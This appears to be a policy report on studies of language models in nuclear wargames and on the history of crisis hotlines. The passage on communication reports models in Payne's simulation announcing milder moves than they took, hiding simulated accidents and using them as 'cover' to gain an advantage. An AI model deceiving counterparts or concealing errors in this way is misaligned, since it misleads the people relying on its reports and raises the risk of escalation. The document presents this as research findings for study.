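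GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 in the calm world, about 0.2% of actions were nuclear. Each run simulated a fortnight and contained several hundred actions, so this amounts to slightly more than one nuclear action per run. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, took nuclear actions far more often, at about 7% of the total. It justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

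Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave some countries the aim of changing the world order and others the aim of preserving it, so countries had conflicting aims even in the calm scenario. All five models they tested are now obsolete, and the gap between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's results suggests that results for one model are a poor guide to its successor.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, both players also announced what they intended to do, and these announcements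 could be false.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76% at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The models differed considerably:

| Share of games in which the model reached at least this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
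| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row is misleading without Payne's accident rule, under which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The 95% figure may also include some accidents.

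Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical nuclear use at about 75%. The two numbers probably count different things, since each game had two players and the percentages in the table correspond to 32 of 42 players, or 76%. Live Science also notes that Payne's paper had not been peer-reviewed.

Eight of the 30 options in the tournament involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats usually failed to make opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move, and only 18% of the time after tactical nuclear use.

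Part of this must come from the game. Every match had a winner, so conceding meant losing, whereas a real government can often settle a dispute on terms both sides can live with. A real leader also has a country to lose. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton, who makes the related point that models may not understand stakes as humans perceive them.

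### The effect of goals and deadlines

League and Dawson expected similar escalation but did not see it at first. Their AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and set their own aims. In the first version, the two sides avoided war, although with some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use.

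The researchers suggest that escalation in these wargames may come from the game's goals rather than the model's disposition. This is tentative because they ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers do not know whether the menu or the goals explain the difference from Payne's results.

Payne's transcripts give them some support. Some of his scenarios warned a player that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited the warning as a reason to press its advantage with a strategic nuclear threat. But goals cannot be the whole explanation. In Payne's scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

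The main rival explanation is training data. Rivera and colleagues suspect that international relations scholars write more about how countries escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that models have absorbed this emphasis. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same model through the same game hundreds of times and change only the goal, and language models make this affordable.

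Deadlines had an even clearer effect. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against another model, and the median of its highest moves was nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of its matches, and the median rose to between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not account for all the change.

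*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports similar results from a separate experiment of 320 games, in which four models each played 20 times under each of four sets of conditions. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. When the researchers told the models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Game theorists would expect something like this, because in the last round there is no future cooperation to protect. Each side therefore has a reason to attack in that round, and a player who expects that has a reason to attack one round earlier.

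These findings matter for real use because an official in a crisis would usually give a model both a goal and a deadline, such as getting the other side to withdraw by Friday. League and Dawson's first two games are therefore only mildly reassuring, since they suggest that a model may look for a way out of the crisis when it has no instructions. Tests of models for this kind of work should include requests with a goal and a deadline.

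### What the models did with communication

Players in Payne's games announced their moves before acting, which was a simple form of communication. They did what they had announced about 70% of the time on average, though Gemini did so only 50% of the time. At low levels of conflict, 84% of Claude's announcements matched its actions. At the middle levels, where nuclear options began to appear, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude early in the game would often have underestimated how far it would escalate at those levels.

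The accident rule in Payne's game bears most directly on inadvertent and accidental escalation. Only the player who had the accident knew it was one, while the opponent saw an escalation and had to guess the reason. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. Jacobs presents this figure as the models exceeding their own judgement, but the simulation inserted the accidents. An honest player might have announced the error straight away, but in the examples Payne discusses, the models did not disclose it and several looked for an advantage. Claude's reasoning stated that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and GPT-5.2's stated that an accident might make it look usefully unpredictable.

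A real government could be tempted in the same way, but unlike the models, it would usually have more to fear from a war than to gain from a rival's confusion. A hotline also lets officials ask questions and supply evidence, rather than only announce their intentions. Payne's result is a reason not to let language models draft crisis messages without close supervision, but it is weak evidence about whether governments would admit to accidents.

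In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, letting the models talk to each other reduced the share of games ending in war from 65% to 42.5% (from 52 to 34 out of 80). The version of Claude in that experiment never went to war in either condition, so the whole improvement came from the other three models, whose rate fell from about 87% to 57%. This is a large effect for a simple measure, but more than half of those models' games still ended in war.

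Rivera and colleagues also let their simulated countries exchange unlimited private or public messages, and escalation still occurred. They did not run a version without messages, so it is impossible to tell whether the messages reduced escalation.

### Models as advisers

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a use in which the US military's European Command gives a language model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest deterrent options for the commander. This is more realistic than putting a model in charge of nuclear weapons, which nobody in this literature proposes.

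*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Specialists from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI prepared 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model had to recommend one of five courses to a named nuclear-armed country: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a December post presenting the results, Scale AI stresses that it does not think AI should make nuclear decisions.

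The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their escalation answers, and almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended both actual nuclear use (1.9% of its answers) and no escalation at all (58%) more often than any other model, a pattern that an average aggressiveness score would have hidden.

These rates look far lower than Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which nuclear use happened at any point. His games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The actual figure would differ because one side's escalation makes the other's more likely, so the decisions are not independent. Still, a recommendation that seems rare in a test can become likely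 over a long crisis if a staff consults the model every few hours.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs. An official who asked once would receive a confident recommendation and could not tell that asking again might produce a different one. A sensible precaution would be to ask several times and treat disagreement as a warning.

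Small changes to the question also affected the models' advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not claim that this is a mistake, since different countries may have good reasons to act differently. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the question included added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) shows that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. If this holds more widely, two governments could put the same question to the same model in their own languages and get different advice.

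### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same wargame to people and to models, whereas the experiments described so far had no human players for comparison. They recruited 214 participants with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academic research and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, where many small Chinese maritime militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams, running 80 games for each set-up.

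The game offered 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also more inclined than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let a new AI-enabled weapon work fully automatically, so a model can match humans on most actions and still differ on one that could start a war.

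The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices but not in others. In the first move, all three were more likely than human teams to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon, though only to select targets. When the researchers asked a model to simulate a discussion among the team's members before deciding, its choices became more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams.

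The president's instructions set three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. With these instructions in the briefing, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels than it was without them, and GPT-4 was less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. The models may have given the first priority so much more weight than the third that the third had little effect. Whatever the reason, adding "avoid escalation" to a prompt is not a reliable safeguard.

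The models were also bad at imitating particular people. Their simulated teams rarely disagreed, and describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the result. This is a serious problem for using a model to predict how a specific foreign leader would respond. Newer models may be better at this. Payne's players produced detailed assessments of their opponents, although several were badly wrong just before a nuclear strike.

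Rivera and colleagues cite other wargames, by Jacquelyn Schneider and co-authors, as evidence that people tend to be more cautious than the models were. Schneider also worked on the Rivera and Lamparth experiments. Human players know that the war is not real, though, and may act differently under attack.

### Human trust in AI advice

The effect of a model's advice depends on how its users treat it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who completed an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

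If this pattern holds in armed forces, the users to worry about are those who have had a short introduction to a system but no long experience of its failures. But the participants were members of the public doing a task with no consequences. In May 2025, researchers ran a related experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but warned that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the US military.

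In the exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, which dealt directly with nuclear command, players trusted human sources more than machines. This result may differ because people become more careful with algorithms as the stakes rise, a tendency that Horowitz and Kahn note in earlier research.

### Accidents and threats involving machines

Diplomats would like to know whether a government reacts more mildly to an incident if a machine caused it. The wargame by Lamparth and colleagues came close to testing this. In its second move, the AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, then described China as either seeking to escalate or trying to preserve the status quo. The human teams responded differently depending on which description they received.

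This is evidence of how people might behave after their own machine has killed somebody, but not of how the victims' government would respond, because the Chinese reaction was scripted. There was also no version in which a sailor made the same mistake. A direct test would describe the same incident to two groups of officials from the country that suffered it, telling one group that a machine was to blame and the other that a person was. It could also vary whether a lost ship or aircraft had a crew.

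Of the expert human teams that took de-escalatory steps in the first move, about 65% took aggressive ones after the misfire, even though they knew their own side had caused the deaths. For teams simulated by GPT-4o, the figure was 86%. The margins of error are wide.

Real accidents may be better evidence than wargames of how military AI could cause escalation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), from the American research organisation RAND, used a wargame to study autonomous systems. It suggests examining past cases in which such systems mistakenly attacked friendly or civilian targets, and recommends that governments assess the escalatory potential of new systems and run more wargames.

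Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. According to Payne's summary of the experiments behind this view, people may find a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over whether to carry it out. The experiments measured perceptions in a survey, and a cabinet with access to intelligence might judge differently. But if leaders believed the finding, those who wanted to look resolute would have a reason to automate part of their retaliation. A fault in that system could then trigger a strike they had threatened but never meant to launch.

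## Hotlines: how they work and how they have performed

In Payne's wargame, players that suffered an accident could have told their opponents, but none did in the examples he discusses. Governments have had dedicated links for such messages since 1963. The equipment has mostly worked. When hotlines fail, it is usually because a government chooses not to use them or because nobody with authority answers at the other end.

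### How a hotline works

The Washington-Moscow hotline, the model for most later ones, carries text between the Pentagon and Moscow and has never been a telephone. Duty officers and translators staff the American terminal around the clock. They have no power to negotiate. They translate incoming messages, pass them to the White House, and send back whatever the president approves.

Its designers preferred text because a leader on the telephone has to respond at once, often through an interpreter, and may react to a tone of voice as much as to the words. A written message leaves a record and gives both sides a few minutes to consult. Each government writes in its own language and relies on its own translators to read the other's messages.

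Chatham House warns that machine translation can miss context. It also suggests that after a meeting each side write down what it thinks the two agreed, to catch any misunderstanding early. Hotline staff could similarly restate a message in their own words and send it back to the other side before their leader acts on it, though this would take time.

In 1963, neither government wanted to show the other its best ciphers, so they chose one-time tape, an encryption method that was already public. The sending machine combined each character of the message with a random character from a punched tape, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to reverse the process. Operators used each tape only once. Someone who tapped the cable without a copy of the tape could learn the length of a message but nothing about its content. Each government supplied the tapes for its own messages through its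 embassy in the other's capital.

Operators test the link every hour by sending each other harmless text. The Americans have used passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain. Tests reveal broken equipment and keep the staff in practice, but they cannot show whether a leader would reply.

Only the two leaders may use this line, and its designers meant it for emergencies. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) points out that a message between leaders bypasses the normal policy process and can leave most of the government and the military uninformed for a time. Lines between armed forces usually carry voice calls between command posts or defence ministries, and are meant to settle an incident before it reaches the leaders. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange formal notices, also work below the level of the leaders.

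### From October 1962 to email

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated through embassies and improvised intermediaries. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that one of Khrushchev's messages took more than 12 hours to process. Moscow began broadcasting messages on public radio because this was faster than diplomatic cable. Kennedy's advisers once had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Soviet intentions.

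Officials had raised the idea of a direct link in 1958 without success. The United States proposed one again on 12 December 1962, in a working paper on the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". The paper warned that one side could mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate act, so preventing unintended escalation was part of the case for the hotline from the start. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, to Washington's surprise. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August.

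The first Washington–Moscow hotline was a teletype circuit that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio route through Tangier. It printed about 66 words a minute, so a 3,000-word letter would have taken around 45 minutes to arrive. The cable was easy to damage, and a Finnish farmer is said to have cut it with a plough.

A 1971 agreement added satellite links to the Washington-Moscow hotline, and these began working in January 1978. The two sides agreed in 1984 to add fax machines, which could send maps and had replaced the teletype by 1986. Since January 2008 the hotline has carried email over a dedicated computer network. Transmission is now almost instant, so nearly all the delay comes from the people at each end.

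Critics doubted that the link would survive a war. Miller cites a Harvard group, which warned in 1983 that it might not last through "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the Australian strategist Desmond Ball, who reached a similar conclusion in 1991. Its survival mattered to Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to promote the idea of a hotline, because he wanted leaders to be able to limit or end a nuclear war as well as prevent one. Survival matters less for an accident in peacetime, but a conventional war in which each side attacked the other's satellites could cut the link before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

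### Lines among the five

Britain tried to join the American-Soviet hotline as a third partner, according to *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, a paper from the Dutch institute Clingendael. Britain got its own line to Moscow in 1967, a year after France. The paper argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for prestige rather than for their use in a crisis. This may be why it is hard to find out whether anyone still tests a line, even when the date it opened is easy to find.

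The leader-level dates below come from Miller's survey. Some are for an agreement and others for the opening of a line. "None identified" means that no public record of a line is known, though one may exist.

| Pair | Leader-level line | Military line | Known to work in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia | 1963 | Syria, 2015; Ukraine war, 2022 | Unconfirmed. In November 2024 the Kremlin said the leaders' line was not in use |
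| US–China | 1998 | Defence telephone link, 2008 | Unconfirmed. The two militaries meet often, but the condition of the links is not public |
| UK–Russia | 1967 | None identified | Unconfirmed |
| France–Russia | 1966 | None identified | Unconfirmed |
| China–Russia | 1998 | Defence ministries, 2008 | Unconfirmed |
| China–UK | None identified | None identified | Gap |
| China–France | None identified | None identified | Gap |

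The table leaves out links among the United States, Britain and France, since allies talk routinely. Miller dates the Syria line to 2016, but the American and Russian militaries signed their agreement on air safety in Syria in October 2015. In 2003, NATO and Russia also agreed on a line between NATO's secretary general and the Russian defence minister.

In February 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that President Macron could simply telephone President Putin, who he said had never refused direct contact, according to the Bulgarian news report *Песков* (Fakti.bg, 2026). The remark suggests that Putin would take a call, but it doesn't show what condition the 1966 line is in.

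China's lack of hotlines with Britain and France matters because their warships also sail in the waters around China. After a collision there, the British or French government would have to work through its embassy in Beijing or ask another government to pass on a message.

### Washington and Moscow, 1967 to 1979

In the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides, and each feared that its partners would drag it into the fighting. They had not used the hotline in the tense weeks before the war, but they exchanged twenty messages over it once the war began.

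On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson then used the hotline as its designers had intended, telling the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet forces in the area might have seen the aircraft, and without the message they would have had to guess why they were there.

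Two days later the hotline made matters worse. Kosygin complained that Johnson's assurances about Israel did not match what Israel was doing in Syria. He threatened military action that "may bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson concluded that he had to look tough and moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted and was ready to stop. Miller also cites research showing that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because the hotline moved faster than ordinary diplomacy.

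Later American leaders used the line to apply pressure too. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he sent a message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Carter said he sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The war of October 1973 was more dangerous for the superpowers. Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel had broken a ceasefire. The next evening he warned that Soviet forces might intervene alone, in a letter that the Soviet ambassador read to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. American officials raised the alert level of US forces worldwide overnight without first warning Moscow. They wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert, and they sent Nixon's written reply only hours later. A working hotline could not prevent a misreading because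 Washington had chosen to signal with a military alert instead.

Brezhnev's complaint about NORAD's false alarm in November 1979 reached Carter five days later. No technical problem had prevented Washington from explaining the alert over the hotline on the morning of the alarm.

### Military lines for Syria and Ukraine

When Russia began bombing in Syria in 2015, its aircraft flew in the same airspace as those of an American-led coalition. The Russian and American militaries set up a telephone line for deconfliction, which means keeping nearby forces from colliding or firing on each other by mistake. Officers used it regularly to tell each other where their aircraft would be flying.

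In *Securing the Signal*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, Steins (2025) agrees that the line worked at first. He writes that Russia then began using it for ambiguous threats, and each side came to doubt what the other said. In his account, Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, they replied that they were staying, and Russia misread the reply and attacked, suffering dozens of casualties.

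This appears to be the battle near Khasham in February 2018, which American officials described differently. They said their officers had called the Russians about an approaching force, and the Russians had said it was not theirs. Many of the attackers worked for Wagner, a Russian private military company. If the American version is right, the question got through quickly, but the Russians either gave a false answer or did not know whose force it was. But the denial also let both governments treat the dead as something other than Russian soldiers, which may have helped contain the fighting.

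On 1 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the US and Russian militaries opened another line, between US European Command in Germany and the Russian defence ministry. American staff tested it daily. By that November, according to US officials, they had used it only once outside these tests, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Nobody has therefore seen how the line works in an emergency. Its rare use is not a sign of failure, since American and Russian forces were not fighting in the same places.

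The status of the leaders' line was less certain. In October 2024 Russia said its emergency hotlines with the United States and NATO remained in place, according to a Reuters headline in Steins's notes. On 20 November, after Washington had let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia, a reporter asked Peskov about the secure line between the presidents. He said it existed and could carry video but was not in use. Both statements can be true, because a line can be connected and tested even if the leaders don't use it. Peskov may also have been expressing displeasure. Either way, the remark gave Washington reason not to count on a quick reply from Putin.

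### Why Beijing suspends contact

An American official suggested setting up a hotline with China in early 1971, before Nixon's opening to Beijing, and thought the Chinese could "easily accept" it. Miller notes that setting it up took nearly three decades. The line dates from 1998 and had its first serious test in 2001.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China detained its crew of 24 for 11 days. The leaders' hotline played no useful part in the crisis. American diplomats and officers could not get their Chinese contacts to answer, and about 12 hours passed before the US ambassador met a senior Chinese official.

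China refused more plainly during the 2023 balloon incident. On 4 February an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Its defence ministry said that American conduct had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A Pentagon official would say that the two militaries especially need to talk when the atmosphere is bad.

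The incidents that worry Washington mostly happen near China, and Chinese officials think the remedy is for American ships and aircraft to stay away. A hotline would make their patrols less risky and therefore easier to continue. Kommersant's *Си Цзиньпин призвал к сотрудничеству ВС Китая и США для урегулирования кризисов*, a Russian report on Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, says that China has also tied military contact to a wider stabilisation of relations and to security guarantees.

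China put a similar condition on nuclear risk reduction in a 2023 working paper for NPT members. According to Steins, China supports better communication only once broader security conditions improve, and Russia has echoed the argument. He regards this as stalling. The position could also reflect a sincere belief that communication achieves little without trust, which Chatham House's warnings about hotlines partly support.

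Suspending contact is also an easy and visible way for Beijing to protest, because it denies Washington calls it wants without using force. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party's leadership, so an officer who picks up the phone in the first hours of a crisis may have no approved position to give. That would explain silence even when Beijing has not decided to protest.

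*Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) finds several competing ideas of "communication" in institutional writing about nuclear hotlines. The Chinese-American dispute over hotlines fits this finding. Washington treats a call as a safety procedure, like a pilot's radio call, while Beijing treats it as a diplomatic act that signals something about the relationship.

The American position is not entirely consistent, since the United States cut off most military cooperation with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 and has suspended military contacts with China in the past. But it has usually tried to exempt emergency lines, which is the better practice. The Chinese argument that these lines encourage risky patrols has some merit, but China lost a pilot in a collision in 2001, and refusing to talk after a collision does nothing to stop the next patrol.

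### American-Chinese military contacts in 2025 and 2026

The longest recent break began in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, policy talks between the defence ministries and regular meetings on maritime safety. *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a UA.News summary of reporting by Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, describes this as a suspension of the hotline and says the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but made little use of it. The two defence chiefs spoke in April 2024. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes their call as one of many contacts at the time.

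In the autumn of 2025 Pete Hegseth, who had succeeded Austin, met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia and agreed to set up military communication channels. Contacts became more regular in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) lists a maritime safety meeting in Hawaii in May and bilateral talks in Canada, where General Yang Zhibin led the Chinese delegation. Yang commands the PLA's Eastern Theater, which faces Taiwan. UA.News says he met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, in the first such in-person talks in two years.

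The most significant promise came from Xi's state visit in September. The Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to speed up this work and to set up a separate channel for AI incidents.

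American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Pentagon director led the American delegation and a senior colonel led the Chinese one, so neither delegation could have settled much on its own. China's defence ministry confirmed the meeting ten days later and described it as the fourth of its kind, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

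Progress on the memorandum then slowed, apparently because of the US side. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, another summary of South China Morning Post reporting, China had proposed the document and wanted it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much it should cover. This account rests on unnamed sources, but it complicates the usual picture of an eager Washington and a reluctant Beijing. Whether China would keep answering calls after another visit like Pelosi's matters more than whether it supports a memorandum while relations are good.

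It is not publicly known whether the draft deals with that. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* reported in mid-November that the procedures, each side's obligations and the officials who could activate the channels were still secret, and that neither side had announced a signing. No signing at or after the Shenzhen summit of 18 and 19 November has been confirmed.

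The declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump made in Shenzhen commits their countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention a hotline (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). In the same week, Chinese and U.S. naval officers met in Shanghai to review how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air (China Military Online, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement*, 2026).

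These meetings are useful because officers are more likely to answer a call from someone they have met. But the experts Kommersant cites think the existing arrangements suit only tactical incidents, such as a collision, and would be inadequate for a nuclear crisis or a confrontation over Taiwan.

### India's accidental missile launch

The closest real case of an unintended launch between nuclear-armed states involved India and Pakistan, which are outside the P5. On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos missile took off during maintenance and crossed into Pakistan. It came down about seven minutes later near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the country. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

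India and Pakistan had two suitable lines, one between their directors of military operations and a permanent link between their foreign ministries, agreed in 2004 to reduce the danger of accidental nuclear war. India used neither to warn Pakistan. The Pakistani military announced the incident the next day, and India acknowledged it only on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction. An Indian inquiry later blamed human error, and the air force dismissed three officers.

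Pakistan did not retaliate. There was only one missile, relations were fairly calm by the two countries' standards, and it landed harmlessly before Pakistani leaders had to decide anything. If the maintenance accident had happened during the fighting of May 2025, when Pakistan reportedly had less than a minute to judge a missile of the same type, few people in Islamabad would have thought it was an accident.

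India's silence is hard to explain as a technical problem. The officers responsible may have needed time to find out what had happened, and perhaps nobody had permission to admit it. Embarrassment and the wish to hide a weakness in an important weapon probably played a part. AI-enabled weapons would make it harder to explain an accident promptly. A crew can usually tell that it has fired a missile by mistake, but the owner of an autonomous vessel might need hours of data to learn why it had turned towards another country's ship.

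### The time a message takes

The delays in these episodes varied enormously:

| Episode | Message or contact | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | Processing of one of Khrushchev's messages | More than 12 hours |
| Middle East, 10 June 1967 | Johnson's reply to Kosygin's threat | Half an hour |
| NORAD false alarm, November 1979 | Brezhnev's complaint to Carter | 5 days |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Ambassador's first meeting with a senior Chinese official | 12 hours |
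| BrahMos launch, March 2022 | India's public explanation | 2 days |

Only the 1967 exchange had a delay close to the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Johnson was already awake and following the crisis, but his half-hour delay would still have exceeded the roughly 26 minutes a government might have to decide how to respond to such a missile. For a missile launched from a nearby submarine, it might have only about six minutes.

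Faster equipment would save little of this time. The state that caused the accident has to notice it, establish what happened, decide to admit it and approve the wording of a message. The other state then has to translate the message, check that it is genuine and get it to someone who can act. India took two days to complete the first set of steps, while delivering the message would have taken minutes.

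Governments could save time by preparing in advance. Steins suggests fixed codes for statements such as "No launch detected", which would need neither drafting nor translation. Governments could also let duty officers send certain messages without asking a minister. With that authority and a prepared statement about an unarmed missile, an Indian officer might have warned Pakistan before the missile landed.

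During a missile alert, a denial prepared in advance would be no more believable than any other denial. A hotline is most useful for incidents that leave hours to talk, such as a collision at sea or an unexplained alert.

### Threats to the link

The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) sorts crisis-line failures by cause. Operational failures come from poor maintenance or a lack of practice, accidental failures from unexpected events such as the farmer's plough, and adversarial failures from deliberate attacks on the system. Institutional failures occur when habits or procedures keep people from using a line that works. Most of the episodes above were institutional failures, though much of the technical work on hotlines concerns deliberate attack.

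An attacker could disable a hotline by breaking into its computers or flooding its connections. Steins also worries about electromagnetic pulse (EMP) weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. A nuclear explosion at high altitude can do this over a wide area, and Steins says several states now have non-nuclear EMP weapons. Losing a hotline would itself be alarming, because each side might suspect the other of cutting it before an attack, and neither could easily tell the other if a third party had done it.

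Synthetic voices threaten telephone calls more than text. Steins cites a 2022 video call in which someone posed as the mayor of Kyiv to several European mayors. German journalists later concluded that the hoaxers had probably re-edited genuine footage without using AI. The mayors had taken an ordinary video call, with nothing to confirm the caller's identity. An encrypted text link with its own keys already offers good protection against this kind of fraud.

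Crisis communication becomes riskier when leaders replace the official hotline with something more convenient. Diplomats often use WhatsApp and Signal as back channels, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* warns that the weak point is usually the personal phone at each end. Mobile networks might also fail in the cyberattacks that precede a war.

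A government can also lie over a perfectly secure line, because encryption only protects messages from outsiders.

### Proposed remedies and CATALINK

Steins proposes stopping impostors by having crisis devices check the sender's fingerprint, iris or voice before sending a message. He rates the voiceprint as the easiest to misuse and the iris scan as one of the hardest. The proposal has practical problems, some of which he acknowledges. Few leaders would give a rival's engineers their biometric data. A device that recognised only a few people could also fail if they were dead or out of reach, just when a replacement would most need it. It would be simpler to keep the secret keys in guarded terminals, as Washington and Moscow have done since 1963, and add a check on the individual operator, with the data kept in his own country.

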